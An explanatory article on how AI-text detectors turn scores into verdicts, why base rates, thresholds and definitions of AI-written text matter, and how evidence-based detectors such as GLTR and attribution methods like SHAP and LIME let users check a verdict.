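# AI-Text Detectors That Show Evidence and Leave the Judgment to the User

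## What an AI-text detector's score means

An AI-text detector is a program that estimates whether a person or a large language model (LLM) wrote a given text. LLMs, such as ChatGPT, compose text by predicting one word after another. Teachers use detectors to check student essays, and editors use them to check freelance copy. Most detectors return a number, the score, and many convert it into a verdict, "human" or "AI". Score-only detectors return nothing more, while evidence-based detectors also return material that lets a person test the verdict, such as marked passages, similar texts or written reasons. The case for evidence-based detectors is that a score alone establishes less than it appears to.

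### From text to score to verdict

*A Survey on LLM-Generated Text Detection* (Wu, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) defines the task in the usual way, as a function D that takes a text x and returns 1 if an LLM generated x and 0 if a human wrote it. In practice, D consists of a model that computes a score and a cut-off that turns the score into a verdict.

One common way to get a score is to train a classifier. The developer collects human texts, typically from before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and generates AI texts with LLMs. Training then adjusts a language model until its output is near 1 for the AI texts and near 0 for the human ones. Raschka (2026) does this with DistilBERT, a small language model, in *Building an AI Text Detector From Scratch*. Raschka warns that the score is the classifier's estimate for the class "AI" given the texts it trained on, and should not be read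 as a general probability that AI wrote the text.

The cut-off, or threshold, is chosen separately from the score and isn't a property of the text. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) write s for the score and τ for the threshold, and the verdict is "AI" whenever s ≥ τ. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of human-written texts with s ≥ τ, which the detector wrongly labels as AI. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of AI-written texts with s ≥ τ, which it labels correctly. Raising τ lowers the FPR, but it also lowers the TPR or leaves it unchanged. Whoever sets τ therefore decides how many missed AI texts to accept to avoid one false accusation.

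Developers often set a threshold by starting from the FPR they are willing to accept. In *IdeaLens*, Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues (2026) set their detector's threshold by scoring about 80,000 human-written documents and finding the score that only 1% of them exceeded. That threshold is 86.3%, so a text with an 80% probability of being AI, according to the detector, gets the verdict "human". This verdict is sensible, but it would surprise almost anyone who saw the percentage.

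A threshold chosen for one kind of writing doesn't carry over to another. Jabarian and Imas found that the best threshold for separating human from AI texts with Pangram, a commercial detector, was 0.002 for restaurant reviews and 1.0 for novels. Some of that difference doesn't matter, because many thresholds work equally well when human and AI scores hardly overlap.

Researchers use the AUROC to compare detectors without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a random AI text scores above a random human text, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. It can mislead anyone who acts on single flags. In *Show, Don't TELL*, Creo and Ranganath (2026) ran 16 detectors on the same 5,000 texts. Two of them, MAGE and Pangram-EditLens, had nearly equal AUROCs of 0.913 and 0.911. But at a threshold that held the FPR to 1%, Pangram-EditLens caught 58.3% of the AI texts and MAGE caught 4.2%.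 The AUROC averages over all thresholds, including ones too lax for a teacher to defend, and a few human texts with very high scores barely lower it.

### What the percentage is a percentage of

Commercial detectors do not all report the same quantity. Turnitin's *How should I review the AI Writing report?* defines its figure as the amount of qualifying text in a submission that likely came from an LLM, which is a share of the document and not a measure of the detector's confidence. Pangram's *What does your AI detection score mean?* (2026) defines its percentage the same way, so 30% on a ten-page paper means roughly three pages. But the score that Pangram supplies to programmers measures the degree of AI assistance on a scale from 0 to 1. *Pangram 3.3* (Masrour, Spero and colleagues, 2026) divides that scale at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 into "human", "lightly AI-assisted", "moderately AI-assisted"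 and "AI".

Writing about the detector GPTZero in *How the Best AI Detector Provides Interpretable Scores*, Adam notes that a single score of 50% could mean either that the result is no better than a coin toss or that AI wrote half the text. To avoid this ambiguity, GPTZero gives separate probabilities for "human", "AI" and "mixed".

What users see also depends on the detector's display settings. To avoid false positives, Turnitin replaces any score from 1% to 19% with an asterisk and highlights no text, according to its help page on the asterisk. When Pangram introduced its four labels, subscribers saw all of them, but Pangram's *Introducing AI Assistance Detection* said free users would see lightly assisted text labeled as human and moderately assisted text labeled as AI. The same essay with the same score could therefore get a different label depending on whether the user had a subscription.

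Even reading the score as the share of a document written by AI requires care. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) reports a trial on a published article that credits some of its passages to ChatGPT. Pangram rated the article 93% human, and some of the credited passages fell in segments that it called human with high confidence. In another trial, identical sentences changed category when the text around them changed. These few trials on composite documents don't give an error rate, but they suggest that a sentence's label depends partly on the surrounding text.

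### Why "95% AI" is not a 95% chance

Creo and Ranganath imagine a professor who submits a student's essay and gets back "95% AI". Even if the product intends this as a probability, it doesn't give the chance that the student used AI, which is how most people would read it. That chance also depends on the base rate, the share of AI-written texts among all the texts being checked.

If AI wrote 50 of 1,000 essays, the base rate is 5%. A detector with a true positive rate (TPR) of 63.8% and a false positive rate (FPR) of 1% would flag about 32 of the AI essays and an average of 9.5 of the 950 human ones. About 77% of these roughly 41 flags would be correct. The other 23% would be essays that students wrote unaided, even though the detector flags only 1% of such essays. Confusing these two error rates is a classic mistake with tests of this kind.

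The same sum has a shorter form, which shows where each part of the answer comes from:

posterior odds = prior odds × (TPR / FPR)

Before anyone runs the detector, the odds that an essay is AI-written are 50 to 950, or 1 to 19. A flag multiplies those odds by 63.8 / 1 = 63.8, giving 63.8 to 19, or about 3.4 to 1, which is again 77%. The starting odds depend on the share of essays that are AI-written, and the detector affects only the multiplier.

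| TPR | FPR | Correct flags | Wrong flags | TPR / FPR | Flag is right, base rate 5% | Base rate 1% | Base rate 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 63.8% | 1% | 31.9 | 9.5 | 63.8 | 77% | 39% | 98% |
| 97% | 0.5% | 48.5 | 4.75 | 194 | 91% | 66% | 99.5% |
| 97% | 0.01% | 48.5 | 0.095 | 9,700 | 99.8% | 99.0% | 99.99% |

*The counts of flags are for 1,000 essays, 50 of them AI-written.*

These rates are illustrative and come from different test sets, so the rows do not rank detectors. Creo and Ranganath measured the pair in the top row for their own detector, TELL. The other figures come from Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), who prompted Google's general-purpose model Gemini 4 Carbon to act as a detector in *Frontier models need only one text*. On public benchmarks, it caught 97% of fully AI-written texts and flagged one of 9,687 human ones, an FPR of 0.01%. One error is too few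 to estimate the rate precisely. A true FPR of 0.05% would also fit, and a flag at the 5% base rate would then be right 99.0% of the time. The 0.5% is the share it flagged among 812 newer news articles that Pangram had labelled human. Desai and colleagues caution that some of those articles may be AI-written, and the 97% beside it in the table comes from the benchmarks, not the news articles. The table does show that small differences in a low FPR matter, since going from 0.01% to 0.5% multiplies the wrong flags by fifty.

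Base rates vary widely in real use. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) reports the results of running GPTZero on nearly 7,500 applications to an American master's programme. GPTZero flagged virtually no essays from the three admissions cycles before ChatGPT's release. In the 2025 cycle, 56% of applicants had at least one of their five essays flagged, although the programme forbade AI. A 5% base rate would be far too low for the 2025 applicants. An essay from 2020 has almost no chance of being AI-written, so a flag on it is almost certainly an error, whatever the score.

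The same calculation applies to the professor's 95%. Detectors can be calibrated so that about 95% of the texts scoring around 95% are AI-written, but the calibration holds for a particular collection of texts. Suppose that collection was half human and half AI, as test sets often are. The prior odds were then even, so a score of 95%, or odds of 19 to 1, means that the evidence from the text multiplies the odds by 19. In the pile of 1,000 essays, the prior odds are 1 to 19, so multiplying by 19 gives even odds. A perfectly calibrated score of 95% therefore corresponds to a 50% chance that an essay in the pile is AI-written, assuming the human and AI essays there resemble those in the collection.

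A better detector would raise the factor, but only up to a limit, as Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, shows with a standard result from decision theory. Imagine that human writers and AI models each produce every possible text with some fixed probability, and that an ideal detector knows all these probabilities. If both sources are equally likely beforehand, its average error is still

½ × (1 − TV)

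where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities lie, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no text could come from both). Only at TV = 1 does the error vanish. Longer texts can carry more evidence and so help, and the remaining error may be tiny. Certainty about one essay, though, would require that no human could have written it, which Schnell calls an audacious claim for ordinary prose.

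### What counts as AI-generated text

All of these calculations assume that each essay is either AI-written or not. In *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text*, Geng and Poibeau (2025) argue that the field has never settled what counts as AI-written. They compare published definitions. One survey counts any text "produced, modified, or extended by a machine", which, read literally, includes a student's own essay after a grammar correction. Wu and colleagues count coherent, grammatical and pertinent content that LLMs generate, but don't say whether this includes a person's draft that an LLM has revised. Geng and Poibeau think that in practice detectors target only what LLMs produce in response to the most common and direct prompts, which is narrower than either definition. This excludes LLM text edited by a person and human text edited by an LLM.

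Their demonstration runs Fast-DetectGPT, an older detector that works from word probabilities, on the opening paragraph of Alan Turing's 1950 paper on machine intelligence. In one configuration, the original scored 33% and a version polished by GPT-4o scored 26%, so AI editing made the text look more human. GPT-3.5's polished version scored 27% when the prompt began "Polish" and 79% when it began "Please polish". One paragraph and one detector prove little about current products, but it is hard to say what the right score for any of these versions would have been.

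People often use LLMs to edit text. Pangram cites an OpenAI study in which two-thirds of writing requests to ChatGPT asked it to modify text that the user supplied. When Rajendhran and colleagues ran Pangram 4 on human essays to which an LLM had made only minor corrections, it flagged 54.6% of them. That is a terrible false positive rate if the corrected essays count as human writing, but a mediocre true positive rate if they count as AI writing. Desai and colleagues' benchmarks count any human text that has passed through an LLM as AI prose, including a set in which the median edit changed 2% of the words. Pangram applies its "AI-assisted" label only above a certain amount of editing, so Desai and colleagues did not score it on those texts.

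A finer vocabulary helps. Rajendhran and colleagues separate a document's ideas, meaning what its author decided to say (claims, events, organisation), from its prose, the words that say it. Either can come from a person or from a model, which gives four combinations:

| | Human prose | AI prose |
|---|---|---|
| **Human ideas** | A student plans and writes an essay alone | A student writes a detailed plan and a model turns it into an essay |
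| **AI ideas** | A student writes an essay from a model's outline | A model writes an essay from a bare topic |

Ordinary detectors respond to a document's prose, while IdeaLens tries to detect AI-generated ideas by classifying a paraphrased outline of the document. Their results differ when the ideas and the prose come from different sources. When models wrote from full human outlines, Pangram 4 flagged 92.4% of the results and IdeaLens 6.8%. When people wrote 50 stories in their own words from AI-generated outlines, Pangram 4 flagged 8% and IdeaLens 68%. That second sample is small, with only 17 writers, all computer scientists, and IdeaLens missed about a third of the stories. Still, the gap is wide enough to show that "was this AI?" contains at least two questions, whether AI wrote the prose and whether it supplied the ideas. A school that allows AI for brainstorming but not for drafting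 needs an answer to the first, and a school with the opposite rule needs an answer to the second.

In a public dispute in August 2026, Pangram rated a *Wall Street Journal* op-ed by the investor Stanley Druckenmiller 100% AI-generated, and Druckenmiller replied that of course he had used AI. Paul Gigot, who edits the paper's opinion pages, defended the piece by saying that what matters is whether the argument is the author's own. That claim is about ideas, so a score for prose cannot test it. IdeaLens gave the op-ed's ideas a 98.3% probability of being AI, well above its threshold. Rajendhran and colleagues add that this is a model's prediction, not direct evidence of how the op-ed was written. Gigot produced no chat logs or other record of the writing.

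## Why show evidence when some detectors are already accurate

In Creo and Ranganath's example, a detector scores a student's essay "95% AI". Suppose the professor accounts for the base rate, finds the odds of AI use high enough, and accuses the student. If the student asks what in the essay made her think so, she can only repeat the number, because the detector gave her nothing else.

### The argument for evidence

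Koike, Kaneko and colleagues in *ExaGPT* (2025) had already raised the same complaint about detectors that return only a label. Both papers introduce an evidence-based detector, and their case for building one runs roughly as follows:

1. Every detector gets some texts wrong.
2. Wrong verdicts harm people.
3. A user who has only a score can neither tell which verdicts are wrong nor defend the ones that are right.
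4. So a detector should also give its user material for checking the verdict.

Koike and colleagues argue that every detector makes mistakes because some people write prose that resembles an LLM's and some LLM prose resembles a person's. They think it would be extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to build a detector that classifies all of it correctly. Creo and Ranganath add that detectors often score lower when other researchers test them. The paper that introduced Fast-DetectGPT reported an AUROC of 0.9887, but three later evaluations reported 0.8405, 0.5533 and 0.4632, the last of which is worse than guessing. Selective reporting, harder test sets, or newer LLMs that write more like people could explain such a drop.

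The harm from false flags is easier to establish. They have put web writers' careers at risk and can ruin a student's standing. Some of the harm falls on people nobody has accused. Creo and Ranganath describe students who add typos to their work, or simplify it, in the hope of avoiding a flag.

A score carries a little information about its own reliability, since a text just over the threshold is more likely to be wrongly flagged than one far above it. But a professor who sees only the score can't distinguish a human essay that scores 99% from an AI essay that scores 99%.

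Even so, the conclusion also requires that seeing the evidence helps people tell right verdicts from wrong ones. A detector could show plenty of evidence that doesn't help them, or that makes them more confident in a mistake. Koike and colleagues test this experimentally. They measure a detector's interpretability by how often people who see its evidence correctly judge whether its verdict is right.

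The best-known detector error is the labelling of the US Constitution as AI-generated, which several news outlets reported in 2023. Memorisation is a likely cause. Famous texts appear many times in LLMs' training data, and LLMs can reproduce them, so a detector that looks for wording an LLM could easily predict will find it in those texts. Developers have since fixed the error, but Creo and Ranganath think that one visible failure of this kind damages trust more than many correct verdicts can repair. They suggest that users would have been more forgiving if the output had included a note that the text was familiar.

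They did not test that suggestion, and users already know that the Constitution predates ChatGPT. The explanation would have been more useful for later texts, because a user who knows that famous wording can trigger a false flag will discount a flag on an essay full of quotations from scripture or statutes.

### Decisions about many texts and about one

A score-only detector is a good tool for keeping errors low, or at least known, over a large collection. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) shows how far that can go. The study relies on an open detector that flagged 1,593 of 20,100 web pages from a control period, or 7.9%, and it treats those flags as errors of the detector. That rate would be disastrous in a classroom, but a researcher who knows it can correct for it. If the detector flags a share q of all pages, the share p that AI wrote is

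p = (q − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Suppose the detector with the 7.9% FPR has a TPR of 70%. If it flags 15% of a new batch of pages, AI wrote about 11% of the batch. This estimate can be sound even though nearly half of the individual flags are wrong.

No such correction exists for a single essay, because the professor either accuses the student or doesn't. Schnell separates three tasks that people often confuse: classifying a text by whether it resembles human or machine writing, tracing it to its actual source, and certifying that a named person wrote it in known circumstances. Benchmarks measure how well a detector classifies, but accusing a student of misconduct requires something closer to certification.

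Evidence-based detectors are meant to help someone judge a single text using information the detector lacks. Creo and Ranganath want users to draw on their own understanding of the writing's context and its alleged author. For example, a professor can discount marked passages that turn out to be phrases from her own assignment sheet, which she couldn't do if the detector gave her only a percentage.

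### Two questions about any piece of evidence

Human-checkable evidence is a specific claim about a text that a reader can verify without trusting the detector. "The style feels artificial" doesn't qualify, because nothing in the text could show it to be false. For a claim that does qualify, a reader has two questions to answer:

- Is the observation true of the text?
- Is it much commoner in AI writing than in human writing?

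Creo and Ranganath illustrate their detector, TELL, with a passage about NFS, a system that lets computers share files over a network. BLOOMZ, an LLM from 2022, wrote the passage. It describes NFS as using two servers, one acting as "both the server and the other as the client". TELL marks this as a contradiction and therefore a sign of AI.

Any careful reader can confirm that the sentence contradicts itself, but it is much harder to tell whether the contradiction points to AI. A lecturer in computing may have watched dozens of students confuse clients and servers in just this way. She would need to know how often the slip appears in AI texts and how often in student texts, and she can't get either rate from the essay itself. The first rate divided by the second measures how strongly the slip points to AI, just as TPR / FPR does for a flag. If 4% of AI texts and 2% of student texts contained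 such a slip, finding one would only double the odds that AI wrote the essay. If the figures were 4% and 0.1%, finding one would multiply the odds by 40.

The answer can also change with time. LLMs of BLOOMZ's generation often lost track of what they had just written, but the strongest models of late 2026 rarely do so within a sentence. In an essay from this year, that slip may well suggest a human writer.

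A reader who sees five marked passages will naturally count them as five reasons, even when they amount to little more than one. Hedged claims, tidy transitions and balanced sentences, for example, all tend to come with a formal style. Multiplying their effects on the odds is valid only if the features occur independently of one another, given whether a person or an AI wrote the text. Developers can test for this in a large collection of texts. A reader with one essay can often check only that the features are present, not how much they count together as evidence.

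### The objection from accuracy

The best current detectors rarely err, at least on benchmarks, although the argument for showing evidence starts from the claim that detectors make mistakes. Desai and colleagues, one of whom works at Pangram Labs, assembled 9,687 English texts that they could trust to be human, including news, student essays, peer reviews, fiction and web pages. Pangram 4.1 flagged none of them as AI-written, and Gemini 4 Carbon, a general-purpose model, flagged one. Both detected 97% of fully AI-written texts. Two other general-purpose models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, flagged 0.1% of the human texts.

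Other researchers have found much the same. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* also reports that Pangram 4 flagged two of the 20,100 control pages, neither of which was among the 1,593 that the open detector had flagged. Even *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) reports no false flags from Pangram or GPTZero on 306 academic abstracts from before the era of LLMs.

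| Source | Human texts | Detector | Flags | Highest FPR that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desai and colleagues | 9,687 benchmark texts | Pangram 4.1 | 0 | 0.03% |
| Desai and colleagues | 9,687 benchmark texts | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1 | 0.05% |
| *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* | 20,100 web pages | Pangram 4 | 2 | 0.03% |
| Karr and colleagues | 306 abstracts, 2013–15 | Pangram 3.2 | 0 | 1% |
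| Karr and colleagues | 306 abstracts, 2013–15 | GPTZero | 0 | 1% |

*If the true FPR were above the figure in the last column, a result with so few flags would have less than a 5% chance of occurring.*

Pangram's own figure for Pangram 4 is lower still, at one mistake in 24,000 documents, or about 0.004% (The Decoder, *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake*, 2026). The rates that first turned universities against detectors were much higher. *AI detectors and the fairness gap* (Do) recounts that Vanderbilt University had put about 75,000 papers through Turnitin in a year. Turnitin had announced an FPR of about 1%, which implied some 750 false flags, and Vanderbilt switched the detector off. At Pangram's claimed rate, the same number of papers would produce about three.

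At such rates, asking people to check the verdicts could even make decisions worse. Among 10,000 essays, 500 of them AI-written, a detector with Gemini 4 Carbon's benchmark rates would correctly flag about 485 and falsely flag one. If a reader checks the evidence for every flag and wrongly dismisses 5% of the correct ones, about 24 more AI-written essays get through, while the check might clear one wrongly flagged student. Someone who thinks a false accusation is far worse than a missed AI-written essay may still accept that. But as detectors improve, readers have fewer mistakes to correct and can still wrongly dismiss just as many correct flags.

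### How far the accuracy extends

The near-zero figures hold for the texts researchers measured them on. Before computing false positive rates, Desai and colleagues removed 2,002 human documents. Some were not in English, and the others were web text that looked machine-translated or had AI-written summaries attached. Removing them is reasonable when the aim is to count only texts whose authorship is certain, but a teacher can't sort a pile of essays this way before running the detector.

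Another test of the detectors used 1,000 American news articles and op-eds from 10 and 11 November 2026, after the release of every model in the test. Nobody knew for certain who had written them, so the test treated Pangram 4.1's verdicts as correct. Pangram labelled 812 articles human and 188 AI. Carbon flagged 0.5% of the 812 as AI, the lowest rate in the test. Claude Fable 5.2 flagged 1.8%, Claude Opus 5.5 flagged 3.4% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, whose weights anyone can download, flagged 20.6%. These flags may not be errors, since Pangram could have missed articles by newer LLMs whose style it doesn't yet recognise.

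The disagreement in the other direction was larger. Carbon flagged only 78% of the 188 articles that Pangram labelled AI. Overall, the two detectors disagreed on roughly 45 in every 1,000 articles, although each had been almost perfect on the benchmarks. Unless they use different definitions of "AI-written", at least one of them was wrong in each of these cases. An editor who gets two contradictory verdicts without reasons can't tell which is right.

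AI-edited text is harder for detectors than text that is wholly human or wholly AI. Carbon recognised the prose as AI in 81% of human documents that an LLM had rewritten or polished, and Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol did only slightly better. These misses may not be failures, since the set includes very light edits, but the 97% figure still applies to only one of the ways people use AI to write.

Karr and colleagues study this middle ground. They took 642 published abstracts from chemistry, computer science, political science and theology, 306 from 2013–15 and 336 from 2023–25. They had Gemini 3 Flash produce three more versions of each: one polished from the abstract alone, one polished using the full article, and one newly written from the article. They scored all the versions with Pangram 3.2 and GPTZero and counted any score of at least 0.5 as a flag.

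| Abstracts from 2023–25 | Pangram 3.2 flags | GPTZero flags |
|---|---|---|
| Originals | 14.9% | 8.9% |
| Polished from the abstract alone | 80.1% | 48.5% |
| Written afresh from the article | 97.3% | 85.1% |

Karr and colleagues do not call the flags on recent originals false positives, because some authors may have used AI. But they see the differences between fields as a sign that detectors treat disciplines unevenly. Pangram flagged 2.1% of the recent chemistry abstracts and 26.6% of the theology abstracts, and scores from both detectors rose with the share of long words and academic vocabulary.

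The older abstracts are evidence against that reading. If theologians' long words cause false flags now, they should have caused them in 2013–15 too. At a rate of 26.6%, Pangram would have flagged about 20 of the 74 older theology abstracts, but it flagged none. More AI use among recent theology authors is a simpler explanation, although human academic prose may also have changed since 2015, perhaps by picking up features of LLM writing. The correlation with long words can't show which explanation is right, because it pools the original abstracts with the AI rewrites.

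The flags on polished abstracts also need careful interpretation. Karr and colleagues present the polishing as a stand-in for permitted language help, but the prompt asked the model to rewrite the abstract, improve the prose and make it sound more human, which goes well beyond correcting grammar. On Pangram's published scale for version 3.3, a score between 0.5 and 0.75 means "moderately AI-assisted". If version 3.2 used the same scale, the label shown to a user would have been accurate for some of the flagged abstracts.

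Their study also shows that people who try to evade detectors often succeed, so the lack of a flag doesn't prove that a person wrote the text.

### Writers working in a second language

The most-cited evidence that detectors treat some writers unfairly is a 2023 study in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for TOEFL, a test of English. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the essays. Schnell recounts that all seven flagged the same 18 essays, and that 89 of the 91 were flagged by at least one. When the essays were edited with AI, the average fell to 11.6%. Do, who runs an education technology company, attributes the pattern to the fact that many detectors measure how predictable a text is. Careful writers who learned English later, Do explains, often use a narrower range of words and sentence structures, which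 makes their writing more predictable.

Schnell cautions that these results concern the detectors of 2023, and current figures for the strongest detectors are very different. The human texts of Desai and colleagues include 657 essays by learners of English. Pangram 4.1 flagged no human text in the English set, so its false positive rate on such essays is unlikely to exceed about 0.5%, less than a hundredth of the 2023 average. Pangram's *Model card* (2026) for version 3.3, from May, lists fewer false positives on non-native English as one of its improvements, which implies that earlier versions produced some.

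GPTZero gave similar results on real applications. In the 2025 admissions cycle that Isley and colleagues studied, it flagged at least one essay from 69.3% of international applicants and 38.6% of domestic ones. That gap seems to come from how many applicants used AI, rather than from the kind of bias found in 2023. GPTZero flagged almost no essays written before ChatGPT's release in either group, and the researchers found no evidence of a higher false positive rate among international applicants or among those who had taken TOEFL or IELTS. However, these applicants were applying to a competitive master's programme, and their English may be better than that of many students.

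Differences in topic and purpose weaken comparisons between groups of writers. *Style as a Confound* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing 13 detectors' scores for the same 135,389 academic documents before and after professional English editing. If unpolished English made text look AI-written, editing should have lowered the scores. Some detectors scored the edited versions lower, but others scored them higher, and the shift was large enough to matter in practice for only 7 of the 13. Whether imperfect English counts against a writer therefore depends on which detector the institution uses.

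The 2023 finding is therefore a warning about weak detectors. A school that uses a free detector of unknown quality can't cite Pangram's figures to defend it. Writers who draft in their own language and have an LLM translate the result face a different risk, because a detector may correctly identify the prose as AI-generated even though every idea is theirs.

### Which reasons survive

Near-zero error weakens part of the case for showing evidence. When a good detector checks ordinary English prose, a user who reads the evidence to catch mistakes will find very few, and may add some by overruling correct results. The argument that detectors are biased against non-native English writers is also weaker than it was in 2023. Three other reasons for showing evidence depend much less on how often the detector is wrong.

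An accused writer needs specific evidence to respond to, even if the detector is rarely wrong. An error rate such as one in 24,000 describes a pool of texts, so it gives a student who says hers is the exception nothing to dispute. If the accusation is that certain paragraphs summarise a source in a stock pattern, she can produce an earlier essay with the same pattern, or the notes she used to write those paragraphs. Evidence also helps the professor explain a correct verdict at a hearing. These benefits depend on the detector showing the evidence that produced its verdict. Otherwise, the student may refute every point without changing the score.

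A second reason is that users may submit kinds of text that a detector's benchmarks don't include. According to *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts*, the documentation for Pangram 4.1 lists AI translations and reference sections as outside the detector's scope and warns that PDF extraction can cause errors. *SnapJudge* (2026), which tests detectors on mathematical writing, notes that software for reading text from page images can insert symbols common in LLM writing into human-written text. A percentage doesn't show that this has happened. If a detector marks the passages behind its verdict, and they are a bibliography or a row of stray symbols, the user can see that something has gone wrong.

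Evidence helps less when the detector misses AI text, because users have little reason to look at the evidence when nothing is flagged. In the *SnapJudge* tests, Pangram's open EditLens model caught 24.5% of AI-written mathematical prose at a false positive rate of 0.1% and did not accurately detect AI-written proofs. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* found that Pangram 4 caught 71% of AI texts in languages other than English, well below its rate in English.

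The third reason is that people disagree about what counts as AI writing. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* argues that even when a detector is highly accurate, people can still dispute what its output means. Suppose a university lets its researchers polish their prose with an LLM but forbids them to have one write the abstract. By Karr and colleagues' figures, Pangram would catch more of the forbidden abstracts than GPTZero, but it would also flag 80% of the permitted ones, compared with GPTZero's 49%. Its greater sensitivity to AI prose would mean more flags on researchers who followed the rule. The university needs to know how the AI was used, which a single score for prose can't show. Evidence from the text may help determine this, for instance by separating signs of AI ideas from signs of AI prose, but Karr and colleagues recommend looking at drafts and revision histories as well.

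Users also no longer have to accept a less accurate detector to get evidence. The general-purpose models that Desai and colleagues tested give quoted passages with their verdicts, and label each passage as evidence of a person or of AI, with a reason. When the researchers changed the prompt to make GPT-6.1 Sol list its observations before its verdict, its accuracy about who had supplied the ideas in AI-written prose rose from 84% to 95%. Its accuracy about who wrote the prose hardly changed.

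## Evidence from word probabilities and feature weights

The oldest kind of evidence about whether an LLM wrote a text is how predictable its words are, since LLMs write by choosing likely next words. *GLTR* (Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush, 2019) shows readers how predictable each word is. Later tools show how much each word or measured style feature raised or lowered a detector's score.

### Colouring words by rank

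GLTR runs a language model over the text. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every word that could come next. GLTR ranks the actual word among these predictions and colours it green if it is in the top 10, yellow if in the top 100, red if in the top 1,000 and purple otherwise.

Take the sentence "She keeps her passport in the freezer next to the peas", with these invented ranks:

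| keeps | her | passport | in | the | freezer | next | to | the | peas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 2 | 240 | 1 | 3 | 1,900 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 30 |
| yellow | green | red | green | green | purple | green | green | green | yellow |

Six of the ten words are green, which is normal for human writing too. The most informative word is "freezer". If the sentence had ended "in the drawer next to the bed", every word after "passport" might have been green. One sentence is too little to judge by, but several hundred words with almost no red or purple would suggest that a machine wrote them. In Gehrmann and colleagues' example, a story about unicorns in the Andes by the 2019 model GPT-2, the generated part has no purple words and very few red ones.

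The method assumes that text generators pick mostly from the top of the list. *The Truncation Blind Spot* (2026) reports that the words people choose have a median rank of 1 or 2 but a mean rank between 50 and 155. Most human words are therefore highly predictable, and a few very surprising ones pull up the mean. The usual settings for generating text cut off low-ranked words, so an LLM can't pick them even when it gives them some probability.

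GLTR also charts the model's entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads probability over possible next words. A low-ranked word is more striking where entropy is low, because the model gave nearly all the probability to other words. Gehrmann and colleagues found that human-written text includes low-ranked words even in those places, while generated text tends not to.

GLTR, which colours each word by how highly a language model ranks it, was tested on 50 documents from each of six sources, three human and three automated. A classifier that used only the share of words in each colour reached an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.63 for one that used the words themselves. The display also helped students spot generated text in a small experiment.

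Anyone can repeat the calculation, because GPT-2 is public. But the ranks come from GPT-2's probabilities, not those of the LLM that may have written the text. *Glitter* (2026), which colours administrative documents by predictability to show where they are hard to read, still uses GPT-2 because commercial providers such as OpenAI and Google don't expose the probabilities. GLTR also calculates the ranks without the prompt. If someone had asked an LLM for a story about a passport in a freezer, the LLM would have given "freezer" a high probability, but GLTR would colour the word purple.

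Rank evidence has also become less reliable. *DetectAnyLLM* (2025) reports AUROCs of 0.61, 0.44 and 0.42 for a score computed from word ranks in three sets of results. In the last two sets, a reader who treated having few surprising words as a sign of AI would have done worse than by guessing.

### Dividing a score among the words

Attribution can explain any detector, including one that makes no use of ranks. It gives each word a number for how much that word moved the score. For their method, SHAP, Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrowed the Shapley value, which game theorists use to divide a team's winnings among its players. The players here are the words and the winnings are the detector's score:

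φᵢ = Σ over S ⊆ N∖{i} of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

N is the set of all n words, and f(S) is the detector's expected score given only the words in S. The last bracket is the change in that score from adding word i to S. The fraction weights these changes so that φᵢ is their average over every order in which the words could be added.

Suppose the whole text is "Delve deeper", and a detector gives these invented scores: 0.40 with both words hidden, 0.70 with only "delve" visible, 0.50 with only "deeper" visible and 0.90 with both. For two words, each weight is ½:

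φ(delve) = ½ (0.70 − 0.40) + ½ (0.90 − 0.50) = 0.35

φ(deeper) = ½ (0.50 − 0.40) + ½ (0.90 − 0.70) = 0.15

The starting score plus the two attributions gives 0.40 + 0.35 + 0.15 = 0.90, the detector's output. Lundberg and Lee show that Shapley values are the only attributions that always add up this way, assign zero to a missing word, and never shrink when a word's effect on the detector grows.

SHAP values add up exactly, but they aren't easy to interpret, because a high number beside one word may reflect that word's combination with others. On its own, "delve" raises the score by 0.30 and "deeper" raises it by 0.10. Together they add another 0.10, which SHAP splits equally between them. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) gives a medical example in which neither fever nor cough raises a patient's risk without the other. The model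 puts the risk at 80 for a patient with both symptoms, against an average of 20, and SHAP credits each symptom with 30 points.

A 100-word text has more than 10³⁰ subsets of words, so software has to approximate the sum. Most detectors also can't ignore a word. Schoenegger, Xia and Roth (2024), in *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text*, hid words by replacing them with a blank marker. They point out that detectors may react to the missing words themselves.

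*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which approximates the detector with a simpler model that holds only near the text in question. LIME deletes words at random to make many variants of the text and runs the detector on each. It then fits a weighted sum to the scores, in which each word present adds or subtracts a fixed amount. Variants closer to the original count more in the fit, and the explanation includes only a few words (ten in Schoenegger and colleagues' tests). If the detector's behaviour around that text is far from a simple sum, the weights will describe it inaccurately.

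In Ribeiro and colleagues' best example, a classifier sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy, but LIME showed that it relied on words from message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. Attribution is very good at exposing this kind of mistake to a developer. A teacher with one essay would find it harder to spot, because few of the words that affect an AI-text detector's score are as obviously irrelevant as "Host".

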